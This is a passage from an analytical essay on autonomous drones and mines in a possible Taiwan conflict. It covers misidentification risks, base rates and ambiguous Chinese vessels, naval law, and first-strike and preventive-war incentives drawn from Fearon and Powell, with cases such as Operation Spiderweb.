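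The 2026 war with Iran has added two confirmed cases. On March 2 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake. That wording suggests a missile battery on the ground, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who blamed at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter. An unverified video described in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) appears to show the fighter attacking from within visual range. If the video is genuine, the pilot could probably have recognized the F-15E by eye.

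On December 4, just after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships near the Strait of Hormuz, an American F-16 went down in the area and its pilot ejected. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes the military's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft." Investigators have not yet published what the crews' displays showed, and the official account does not mention an autonomous weapon.

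A person fired at each of the two airliners, so requiring human approval would not have saved them. It would have helped more in April 2003, when the Patriot's automatic setting removed the last chance to question the false target. Flight 752 is the closest parallel to Taiwan's position under Hellscape. The Iranian crew expected an attack, had lost contact with its commanders and had to judge alone, as Taiwan's scattered launch crews might have to.

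### Why rare enemies lead to mistaken shots

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were in the field, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for an enemy, and even a very rare error was likely to happen. Iraq fired few missiles for them to shoot at, so the Patriots engaged only nine, compared with the two friendly planes they shot down.

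Suppose 100 of the 1,000 vessels in an area are hostile, and a drone's software classifies hostile and harmless ships alike with 95% accuracy. It flags 95 of the hostile ships, but it also flags 5% of the 900 harmless ones, which is 45. Of the 140 ships it flags, 45 are harmless, or nearly one in three. This proportion depends on the base rate, the share of vessels that are hostile.

| Hostile ships among 1,000 | Hostile ships flagged | Harmless ships flagged | Share of flagged ships that are harmless |
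|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 98% |

The 95% accuracy figure is an assumption, and a drone's real accuracy would change with weather, distance and Chinese deception. But a tester who measured 95% accuracy on an equal mix of warships and merchant ships could reasonably call the software good. If an officer then switched it on in ordinary traffic, where warships are rare, most of the ships it identified as warships would be merchant ships.

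Designers can make the software more cautious. If it flagged only 1% of harmless ships but caught only 80% of hostile ones, it would flag 89 ships in the case with 100 hostile ships, nine of them harmless. The share of flagged ships that were harmless would fall from 32% to 10%, but the software would miss 20 hostile ships instead of five.

A second check could help more. If two independent checks both had to flag a ship, they would together flag about 90 hostile ships and two harmless ones. Real checks are rarely independent, because whatever fooled the first often fools the second. In 2020, the Iranian crew that shot at Flight 752 fired a second missile about 30 seconds after the first, relying on the same misaligned equipment. Similarly, a ferry that looks like a landing ship on one drone's camera will probably look like one on the next drone's too. Pairing a radar with a camera would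 work better because different things fool them, but carrying both raises the price of a drone that is meant to be cheap.

### Ships that fit both classes

The example assumes that every vessel is either hostile or harmless. China has many that could be both.

China has thousands of fishing boats, and some belong to a maritime militia that takes orders from the armed forces. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect militia crews in an invasion to use corner reflectors, which make a small boat look large on radar, along with false radio signals and false heat sources. These tricks are aimed at the sensors that a cheap self-guiding drone would carry. They would cause Taiwan to waste weapons and make real fishing boats harder to tell from decoys.

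Civilian ferries are a bigger problem because China plans to use them as troopships. According to the Belfer Center, the PLA had access to at least 63 ferries that vehicles can drive onto by 2019, and it has included such ships in large exercises since 2022. Beijing also requires shipbuilders to make civilian vessels suitable for military use. Software might identify one of these ferries correctly but be unable to determine whether it was carrying a tank battalion or civilian passengers.

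China's coast guard has based the design of some of its cutters on a navy frigate, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *Shrinking the Strait*, so a ship's outline may not show whether it is there for police work or war. A research ship's purpose can also be unclear. CSIS's *Skirting the Shores* describes the *Zhu Hai Yun*, a Chinese research vessel that can launch more than 50 aerial, surface and underwater drones. The data it collects has civilian uses and can also support military intelligence.

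Under the law of war, whether a ship is a lawful target depends on what it is doing as well as what it looks like. An enemy ferry becomes a lawful target when it carries troops, and a fishing boat loses its protection when it scouts for a navy. The Belfer study notes that a weapon out of contact with its operators would have to apply the law of armed conflict by itself, and it recommends that military lawyers and targeting specialists help train the software. That training can't supply facts the sensors miss, such as what is on a ferry's vehicle deck.

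Decoys can also divert a weapon from a warship to a bystander. In 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at what they took to be a British aircraft carrier. The British escorts launched clouds of metal strips to confuse the missiles' radar, and the Exocets hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned to carry helicopters and supplies, killing twelve men. The attack was lawful because the ship was serving the British fleet, but the missiles would have struck a neutral container ship just as readily. An invasion fleet using decoys near a shipping lane could divert many missiles onto bystanders.

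### Invasion

The outer layer of Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan largely avoids the classification problem, because its weapons would attack any ship they met. This is defensible if nearly every vessel in the area belongs to the invader. The bombardment of Taiwan before the crossing would give merchant ships strong reason to leave, as the fighting in 2026 drove most tankers away from Hormuz.

Some neutral ships could still be there, especially if China turned an exercise into an attack with little warning. Suppose 300 Chinese vessels and 15 neutral ones were in the outer layer and Taiwan damaged 80 ships at random. About four of the 80 would be neutral. Software that was right 95% of the time could bring that below one, but it would also ignore 5% of the Chinese fleet. The software would therefore be most reliable in an invasion, when Taiwan would need it least, but it would still be worth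 having because sinking four ships from countries whose help Taiwan wanted would be a serious political loss.

The plan already includes some cheaper filters. Drone boats would attack only inside set areas, and some underwater vehicles could compare a ship's magnetic field or engine noise with stored examples, which could keep them from attacking a small trawler. A trigger that only counts passing ships does not protect neutral ones, because a vehicle set to attack the fourth ship may hit a Panamanian bulk carrier.

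A mistake during an invasion would also cause less escalation than the same mistake at other times, because the war would already have begun and Beijing would have no reason to treat a sunken ferry as a new kind of provocation. Mistakes could still matter later, when the two sides were trying to stop fighting.

### Blockade and quarantine

In a quarantine, most ships near Taiwan would be ones Taiwan wanted to protect. The Belfer study predicts that Beijing would announce "enhanced customs inspection rules" and station coast-guard and maritime safety vessels near the ports of Taipei, Taichung and Kaohsiung. China rehearsed this positioning in October 2024, in an exercise with 153 aircraft and 43 ships. Militia boats crowding the same waters would make it harder to tell fishing boats from enforcement vessels.

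Beijing could board every ship or only a few, detain them for hours or days, and let food through while stopping weapons. No sensor could show which of these acts amounted to an attack. A cutter sailing beside a tanker may be escorting it, inspecting it or forcing it toward a Chinese port. A government has to decide whether to treat a forced diversion as war.

This difficulty is one reason the Belfer study expects American leaders to avoid using fully autonomous weapons in a blockade. Programmers would struggle to write instructions that were neither too aggressive nor too passive, and leaders on both sides would want to judge for themselves when the other had gone too far. The weapons would also bring little military benefit, because crewed or remotely controlled ships and aircraft can carry out the likely American responses of watching Chinese ships, escorting merchant vessels and blockading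 China in return. The study expects commanders to use less autonomous systems instead, for jobs such as gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines in defensive positions.

Advanced mines also attack without a person's approval. The Hammerhead, an American mine under development, detects passing ships by sound, compares their signatures with those of hostile vessels and releases a homing torpedo. Signatures might distinguish a Chinese destroyer from a container ship, but they would help much less against a quarantine run by coast-guard cutters. The mines make more sense as a barrier against escalation to invasion.

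These forecasts are about American leaders. Taiwan might be more willing to take risks if its fuel were running out. But it would have more to lose from a mistake, because a single drone strike on a gas tanker could scare off the shippers the island depends on and give Beijing an excuse to tighten the blockade.

Hellscape may therefore deter an invasion without deterring coercion. David Sacks argues that, with Taiwan's existing defenses, the United States and Taiwan have deterred an attack but have "failed to deter Chinese coercion below that threshold." He warns that focusing only on denial "cedes space" to China in the grey zone.

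Hellscape could also push Beijing toward coercion. A Chinese leader who wants progress on unification but expects an invasion to bring too many losses might turn to a quarantine instead of giving up. Drones did not start the present pressure campaign. Sacks dates it to 2016, when Tsai Ing-wen became Taiwan's president, seven years before Replicator. He attributes the campaign's growth mainly to Beijing's belief that it risks little because neither Taipei nor Washington will respond forcefully. That explanation would hold without drones, though a stronger defense against invasion would add to the incentive.

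A shift from invasion to quarantine would still save many lives at first and leave time for negotiation, but it might not last. A blockade would put Chinese warships around the island, and according to the Belfer study, the United States would then have less time to notice if China switched to an invasion. The waters would still be full of merchant ships and fishing boats when Taiwan had to decide whether to release weapons that attack anything they meet.

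### Grey-zone encounters

Almost nothing in a grey-zone encounter is an armed attack, so the last row of the table applies. A system that fired whenever its software detected an attack would be wrong nearly every time. Jamming is also usually lighter than in war, and a slow drone circling over an island gives people minutes to decide what to do, so Taiwan gains very little by letting software decide.

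Taiwan has had one apparent success in which people made the decision to shoot. In the summer of 2022, small drones from China repeatedly flew over its garrisons on Kinmen and other nearby islands. The military let troops fire on them without proving who had sent them, and on September 1 soldiers shot one down. The Global Taiwan Institute article says such flights over the outlying islands effectively stopped. It recommends clear rules for who may fire and under what authority, because civilian, armed and decoy drones are hard to tell apart.

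The 2022 shootdown is an encouraging but small episode. Losing a hobby drone matters little to China, and the PLA may be less willing than a civilian operator to back down. The shootdown also did not stop China from sending a military drone into Taiwan's airspace in January 2026.

A drone incursion or shootdown could also look like an act of war, according to an August 2025 RSIS commentary, and the two militaries have little direct contact to correct that impression. In October 2022 Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, applied the phrase "first strike" to China's drone flights. Treating an incursion as the first strike would let Taiwan respond despite its pledge not to shoot first, but it would also make identifying the drone correctly more important. The commentary says both sides had shown restraint up to then.

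Unarmed drones carry much less risk, because one that mistakes a trawler for a militia boat only wastes the coast guard's time. Sacks wants Taiwan to watch Chinese forces with cheap uncrewed systems instead of the fighters and frigates it now sends out. Taiwan has begun to build such a force, and its coast guard has received its first V-BAT surveillance drones from the American company Shield AI (Singsit 2026, *Taiwan Coast Guard receives first batch of V-BAT UAVs from Shield AI*).

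Taiwan also tested coordinated autonomous groups in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Trial | What the machines did |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | SeaShark drone boats off Pingtung, in southern Taiwan | Carried out a surveillance mission together without direct human control |
| Early August | Three Mighty Hornet III aerial drones | Searched an area together |
| September | Several types of attack drone in a joint military exercise | Took part in Taiwan's first such combined drill |
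| October | Twenty patrol drones in two groups, in simulation only | Flew in coordination for proposed coast-guard work |

Shield AI's Hivemind software ran the drones in the first two rows. Liao's *Shield AI and Thunder Tiger demo autonomous USV swarm in Taiwan* (2026) reported the boat test, and TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* adds that the boats identified and escorted a vessel. Liao's *NCSIST and Shield AI complete autonomous drone mission* (2026) reported the search by aerial drones. The third row comes from AsiaOne's *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push* (2026) and the fourth from EconoTimes' *Taiwan Funds AI Coordination Research for Maritime Patrol Drones* (2026).

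The boat test is the most relevant to mistaken targets, because a drone in Hellscape's outer layer would need to find and identify vessels. But identifying one vessel in a demonstration is little evidence that a drone could tell hundreds apart, and the companies gave no error rate in their announcements. The October project is further from use. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* presents it as an answer to China's grey-zone tactics, but the researchers have not yet flown the system over the sea.

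Chinese crews may not be able to tell a patrol boat from one that carries explosives. A SeaShark that follows a cutter at close range might look like a harmless escort or the start of an attack. To keep its patrol boats from being mistaken for armed ones, Taiwan could paint them differently, keep them at a set distance and say publicly that they are unarmed, though this would work only as long as they stayed unarmed.

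China may bring similar machines into its own disputes. Chinese coast-guard researchers have proposed ringing islands in the South China Sea with uncrewed defenses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress* (2026). Vehicles in the middle ring would jam intruders, and attack drones and uncrewed boats and submarines in the inner ring would destroy any threat that got through. If Beijing adopted the plan and let software choose the targets, it could endanger Filipino fishermen in peacetime, and the Philippines has a defense treaty with the United States.

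### Danger zones, mine law and late activation

A government can reduce mistakes without improving its software by persuading harmless ships to leave. If a public warning kept away 90% of the harmless ships in the earlier case of 1,000 vessels, 100 of them hostile, only 90 harmless ships would remain. The software would wrongly flag four or five of them, and the share of flagged vessels that are harmless would fall from 32% to less than 5%.

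Warnings can't prevent mistaken attacks if the ships and aircraft at risk don't receive them. In December 1988 an American jet fired a Harpoon missile with a dummy warhead during an exercise near Hawaii. The Navy had warned ships to keep out of the area, but the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* had left port before receiving the notice. The missile locked on to the freighter instead of the practice target and killed a sailor. Earlier that year the *Vincennes* had tried to warn Flight 655 by radio, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive.

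Declaring a zone doesn't make everything inside it a lawful target. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of war at sea by naval and legal experts, a country keeps its duties toward protected ships inside such zones. The rule in Hellscape's outer layer would therefore need an exception for plainly neutral vessels, unless there were strong grounds for believing that none were left.

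Kaohsiung and Taichung, two of Taiwan's main ports, face the strait, so a danger zone big enough for the outer layer would stop much of Taiwan's own trade. In an invasion that trade would already have stopped, but during a blockade the zone would help China cut it off. Smaller zones off the landing beaches, away from the port entrances, would disrupt less trade and could come into force earlier.

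Mines have the oldest rules of this kind. A 1907 Hague Convention requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour and anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose. Countries must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and announce the dangerous areas as soon as military needs allow. They may not mine an enemy's coast solely to stop its trade. After the United States secretly mined Nicaraguan harbors in 1984, the International Court of Justice ruled that its failure to give warning had breached the humanitarian principles behind the convention.

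The convention's text covers mines that explode on contact, so it does not directly govern an underwater vehicle that detects engines by sound or a drone that searches by radar, but its main duties would suit these weapons well. Taiwan could publish the boundaries of a mined area without revealing where each mine lay, and the announcement would help deterrence and protect shipping.

Taiwan could lay weapons early and keep them inactive until an invasion was under way. Armies once defended harbors with mines that soldiers on shore could switch on and off through electric cables, so that friendly ships could pass. Cables would work for mines within a few kilometers of a beach. Radio jamming couldn't interrupt them, but bombs might cut the cables or kill the soldiers operating them. Farther out, Taiwan would have to use sound signals through the water or timers, or wait until the last moment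 to launch the weapons.

A fleet travelling at 15 knots takes nearly three hours to cover the last 80 km to the beach. That is enough time to switch on a weapon already in place, provided somebody sees the fleet and the order gets through. If China had already spent weeks blockading the island, with warships close to the coast and ferries moving among them, Taiwan's officers would have much less time to decide which movement was the invasion, and more harmless ships to distinguish from it.

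## Pressure to strike first

A war over Taiwan could also begin without either government misjudging the situation, if each expects to do much better by attacking first than by waiting. Whether autonomous weapons add to this pressure depends largely on how many of them would survive an opening attack.

### When no peaceful deal can hold

In 1995 the American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when war harms both of them. Two sides that agreed on the likely result could divide the prize to match it and avoid the damage. To explain one reason they might still fight, he compared them to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to do so.

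Let the whole prize be worth 1. Side A has a chance p_f of winning it if A strikes first, and a lower chance p_s if B does. War costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, both measured as shares of the prize. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p_f − c_A, which is what it expects from attacking. B will keep the peace only if A's share is no more than p_s + c_B, because otherwise B would do better by attacking. A division that satisfies both sides exists only if

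p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

The advantage of striking first must therefore be no larger than the combined cost of the war. The first two rows of the table use costs of 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B, and the third row halves both costs.

| A's chance of winning | First-strike advantage | Combined cost of war | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 striking first, 0.40 if B does | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Yes |
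| 0.75 striking first, 0.35 if B does | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | No |
| 0.60 striking first, 0.40 if B does, at half the cost | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.50 | No |

In the second row, both sides would still prefer an even split to a war they started at the same time. If each had a 50% chance of winning such a war, A could expect 0.35 and B 0.30 after costs. But A could expect 0.60 by attacking first, so it has no reason to keep a promise to settle for 0.50.

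The third row shows why cheap uncrewed weapons could be dangerous even if they gave the attacker no advantage. A government that expects to lose only machines has less to lose from a war, so a first-strike advantage that was once too small to prompt an attack may become large enough to do so. This applies mainly to clashes between drones and patrol boats, not to an invasion.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons, and attacking first also had political disadvantages. He thinks such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal. In the first row, a deal can give A a share between 0.45 and 0.60. If the first-strike advantage grew from 0.20 to 0.30, that range would shrink from 15 points to five, and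 a small misjudgment of the other side's resolve could start a war.

He also points out that some technologies make total victory or total defeat more likely without favoring whoever moves first. Leaders who care most about survival may then be less willing to fight. An invasion fleet facing thousands of untested drones might land an army or lose ships that China could not replace in time. That risk could deter a cautious leader even if the average result looked acceptable.

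### What an opening attack would destroy

The advantage of striking first in the Taiwan Strait depends on how much of Taiwan's defense an opening Chinese bombardment would destroy and how much Taiwan could gain by hitting the invasion fleet before it sailed.

Taiwan's fighter aircraft give China a strong reason to strike first, because attacks on a few runways could keep them on the ground. Taiwan is spending $12.5 billion on new and upgraded F-16s, which will give it about 210, but only 17 of its airfields have runways they could use. *Runway Trap*, a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, simulates repeated Chinese attacks on those runways. At Ching Chuan Kang, the base with Taiwan's longest military runway, five well-placed cuts would leave no strip long enough for a fighter to take off.

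The simulation assumes that Taiwan needs 24 hours to repair a military runway and that China strikes again whenever one reopens. China's older short-range ballistic missiles could ground the fighters at their six main bases for more than two weeks, and long-range rockets could extend that to nearly a month. Even if Taiwan used every suitable airfield, more than tripled the interceptors guarding its runways and matched American repair times, the closure would still last 56 hours. The model favors China by assuming that China always knows which runways are open, but it leaves out China's bombers and newest missiles.

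Two days without Taiwanese fighters would be valuable to an invader. The Stimson Center cites research in which modern amphibious landings succeeded only 14% of the time without air superiority. Aircraft in hardened shelters might survive the first missiles but be unable to take off if the few runways they all depend on were damaged.

Small drones that take off from a truck or a catapult can be spread across many sites, so more of them can survive a first strike. In a hypothetical case, Taiwan has 10,000 attack drones. If it divides them evenly among ten depots and China destroys nine, 1,000 drones remain. If it hides them in 500 places with 20 drones each, and China finds and hits a third of the sites, about 6,700 remain.

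Scattering the drones also makes them poor targets for expensive missiles. Taiwan's proposed budget implies a ceiling of $32,000 per drone, so twenty would be worth at most $640,000, while the Stimson Center estimates that a Chinese short-range ballistic missile costs $1 million to $2 million. China's long-range rockets are a bigger threat because they cost roughly $100,000 to $600,000 each, but they can only hit sites that Chinese intelligence has found.

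The Stimson Center recommends mobile missiles and drones for this reason, but it did not simulate how many would survive. Its evidence is that mobile air defenses have been hard to destroy in Ukraine and that American aircraft struggled to find Iraq's Scud missile launchers in 1991. Russia's Rubicon unit destroyed many Ukrainian drone crews, but over a long campaign. Losses that build up over weeks weaken Taiwan but give Beijing little reason to attack on a particular day.

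Drones give an enemy a reason to strike first if they share a bottleneck, such as one command network, one type of launcher or one store of warheads. Large surveillance drones that take off from runways are vulnerable to attacks on those runways, as F-16s are.

Long-range weapons increase the second part of the advantage, Taiwan's gain from shooting first. A transport is much easier to hit in port than in the middle of the strait because it is stationary, probably surrounded by other ships, and close to landmarks that a drone can navigate by. The long-range drones that Pettyjohn and Campbell want could attack ships during loading. Taiwan has promised not to fire first, but Chinese commanders who saw those weapons leaving storage might not rely on that promise.

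### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine has shown that small drones can carry out a surprise attack far from the front. On June 1, 2025, its security service launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of which were thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. Operation Spiderweb took 18 months to plan. According to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defense intelligence company Janes, agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and hid the drones in wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. Pilots probably controlled the drones over mobile phone networks, with onboard AI as a backup if the signal failed.

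Ukraine said the 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft. Janes compared videos of the attack with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed (11 bombers and a transport), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, also gives 12 destroyed and reports an American estimate of about ten. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* describes satellite evidence of 15 destroyed aircraft and drone footage of up to 23 hits. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports a NATO official's figures of 10 to 13 destroyed and about 40 damaged.

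The independent counts of destroyed aircraft agree fairly well, but the number damaged remains uncertain. By Janes' count, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed. Hanacek and Richards's *The Arsenal of Autonomy* presents the operation as a lesson for Taiwan, but it overstates Russia's losses at more than a third of its nuclear-capable bombers. Russia lost seven of its roughly 52 Tu-95MS heavy bombers, about 13%, and none of its other heavy bomber, the Tu-160.

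Russia's response was milder than many expected. On June 6 it launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukraine and called it retribution, but the attack was no more intense than several earlier ones, according to Baev (2025) in *Russian retribution for daring Ukrainian strike is postponed. Perhaps indefinitely*. He suspects that Russia had planned something bigger, because Ukraine hit Russian missile launchers as they moved into position. He also thinks Moscow wanted to avoid new sanctions, more Western arms for Ukraine and a quarrel with President Trump.

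Russia made no nuclear response either, although the bombers belonged to its nuclear forces. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, argues that Russia had turned the bombers into conventional weapons by using them to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine. Aircraft also make up only 12 to 13% of Russia's nuclear delivery systems. Ten days after the attack, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia's nuclear deterrent had suffered no significant damage, The Kyiv Independent reported.

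This restraint is weak evidence about how China or Taiwan would react to a similar attack. Russia had been fighting Ukraine for more than three years and was already bombing it heavily, so it had few ways to escalate short of nuclear weapons. A country hit by a surprise attack at the start of a war would have many more ways to escalate.

Spiderweb is better evidence that such an attack is feasible. It took so long to prepare that a government couldn't improvise one in a crisis. Once the weapons were in place, however, the government would have to use them before the enemy found them. Container trade across the strait could let both sides smuggle drones in, but Taiwan would be much more vulnerable. Russia moved many of its surviving bombers to the Far East, mainly to a base about 8,000 km from the war, according to The Insider. Taiwan is less than 400 km long, so it couldn't move its aircraft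 nearly that far away within its own territory.

Better shelters would reduce the reward for this kind of attack, but militaries have been slow to build them. Russia began discussing shelters for its bombers after Ukrainian drone attacks in 2022 and still had none in June 2025. American tanker and radar aircraft were parked in the open when they were hit during the 2026 war with Iran, CEPA notes.

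### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state starts a preemptive war because it thinks its opponent is about to strike, and a preventive war because it expects worse odds if it fights later. Hiding Taiwan's drones reduces Beijing's motive for preemptive war but can strengthen its motive for preventive war, because Beijing then expects to face a defense that it could not destroy in an opening bombardment.

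Beijing can feel preventive pressure without fearing an attack from Taiwan. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Germany in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia could push its interests in the Balkans further, whether or not Russia ever attacked. Similarly, a Taiwan safe from invasion might move toward formal independence. Taipei could promise not to, but no outside authority could hold a later, stronger government to that promise.

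*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains when a shift in power leads to war. The side that is stronger now will refrain from attacking only if peace gives it at least as much as fighting immediately would. Its rival can offer concessions, but can't credibly promise to keep making them once it has grown stronger. If the shift is large and fast enough, no credible offer is worth as much to the stronger side as attacking now. A slower shift leaves more time for concessions while that side can still enforce them.

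Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a version of the same problem, because a government that keeps talking gives its enemy the chance to attack first. When both sides care about the long run, preventive war becomes attractive if D(1 − d) > d, where D is the fall in the stronger side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys.

Suppose Beijing has a 50% chance of taking Taiwan now and will have only a 30% chance in 2028. If it waits, it will have to leave Taiwan with at least as much as Taiwan could expect to get by fighting then.

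| | War destroys 10% of the prize | War destroys 30% of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's expected share if it attacks now | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| The most it can expect if it waits | 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37 | 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51 |
| Better choice | Attack now | Wait |

The same 20-point shift leads to war in one case but not in the other. A drone program is therefore most dangerous if Chinese leaders expect it to be very effective soon but think they would lose little in a war today.

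Both assumptions are doubtful. Taiwan's drone program has already missed one target and suffered budget cuts and delays. If Beijing saw only a 30% chance that the full 20-point shift would happen on time, and no shift otherwise, its expected loss would be six points. China is also getting stronger. If new landing craft and anti-drone weapons added 15 points to its chances over the same period, even a successful Taiwanese program would leave China only five points worse off.

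An invasion also takes a long time to prepare, because China would have to gather ships, requisition civilian vessels, stockpile fuel and ammunition, and wait for suitable weather. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider the shortage of landing craft a major weakness, and they describe the 2027 date for readiness as an internal benchmark. If China rushed to invade before Taiwan's drones arrived, it would have to use the forces it had, and its visible preparations would give Taiwan reason to speed up its own.

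Beijing has less risky ways to slow the program than invading. It could restrict exports of parts, pressure foreign suppliers or encourage opposition in Taipei to the drone budgets. Invasion would become the better choice only if waiting seemed far more dangerous than the likely consequences of a war, including sanctions and possible fighting with the United States.

The historical record is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks that preventive fears in 1914 mainly made German leaders more willing to run risks, and the political scientist Jack Levy thinks such fears are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

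In Powell's account, a state may also attack because deterring an enemy forever could cost more than fighting it once. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment, though he never started one. Cheap drones should weaken this motive because they cost very little compared with a war.

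### Mining and dispersing early

Some of Taiwan's defenses work only if the government acts before an attack begins. Pettyjohn and Campbell want an early decision on mining because Chinese aircraft would hunt minelaying ships once war began. If Taiwan's four minelayers could each lay 100 mines a day, they would have 2,800 in place after a week, but none if an attack sank the ships in port before they started. Pettyjohn and Campbell also suggest mines that aircraft could drop during a crisis, but most of those aircraft need runways, which China would attack first.

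Mines therefore give both governments a reason to act early. Taipei gains by laying them before it is sure that an attack is coming, and Beijing gains by attacking before Taipei has finished. Small drones and underwater vehicles that could lay mines after a Chinese bombardment would reduce this pressure, if Taiwan had the lighter mines they need.

Beijing might not see early mining as purely defensive. It could conclude that Taipei was frightened, or that Taipei was about to do something it expected China to answer with force, such as declaring independence. Fearon's work on signals suggests that mining would at least be a believable sign of resolve. Governments have reason to exaggerate their resolve, so their statements are weak evidence of it, but a government that planned to give in would be unlikely to endanger its own fishing boats and shipping.

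The same features make the signal dangerous. Fearon argues that actions convincing enough to show resolve often create a real risk of war. In 1914, relatively few such actions were enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to fighting, because leaders thought striking first gave a large advantage.

China could exploit the dilemma with repeated exercises that looked like preparations for an invasion. If Taiwan laid mines each time, it would disrupt its own trade and then have to clear the mines. If it stopped responding, it might wait too long when the real invasion came. Taiwan could avoid some of this by laying a limited minefield off its beaches in a calm period and announcing it, so that it would need to make fewer sudden changes in a crisis. It would have to accept years of disruption to shipping and fishing.

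Dispersing drones creates a similar problem. In the example of 10,000 drones, an attack would destroy 9,000 if the depots were full but about 3,300 after dispersal. Moving the drones could shift the balance within days, the kind of large, rapid change that Powell considers dangerous. Chinese commanders who saw trucks leaving the depots would know they were losing their best chance to destroy the drones.

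Keeping half of the drones permanently dispersed would reduce that incentive. An attack on the first day would destroy about 6,200 drones instead of 9,000, so China would gain much less by striking before the rest moved. Taiwan would need more guards, maintenance crews and places to update the software, and hundreds of small units would have live weapons in peacetime. Storing the warheads separately would make an unauthorized launch less likely, but crews would need time to fit them, which would restore some of the incentive to strike first.
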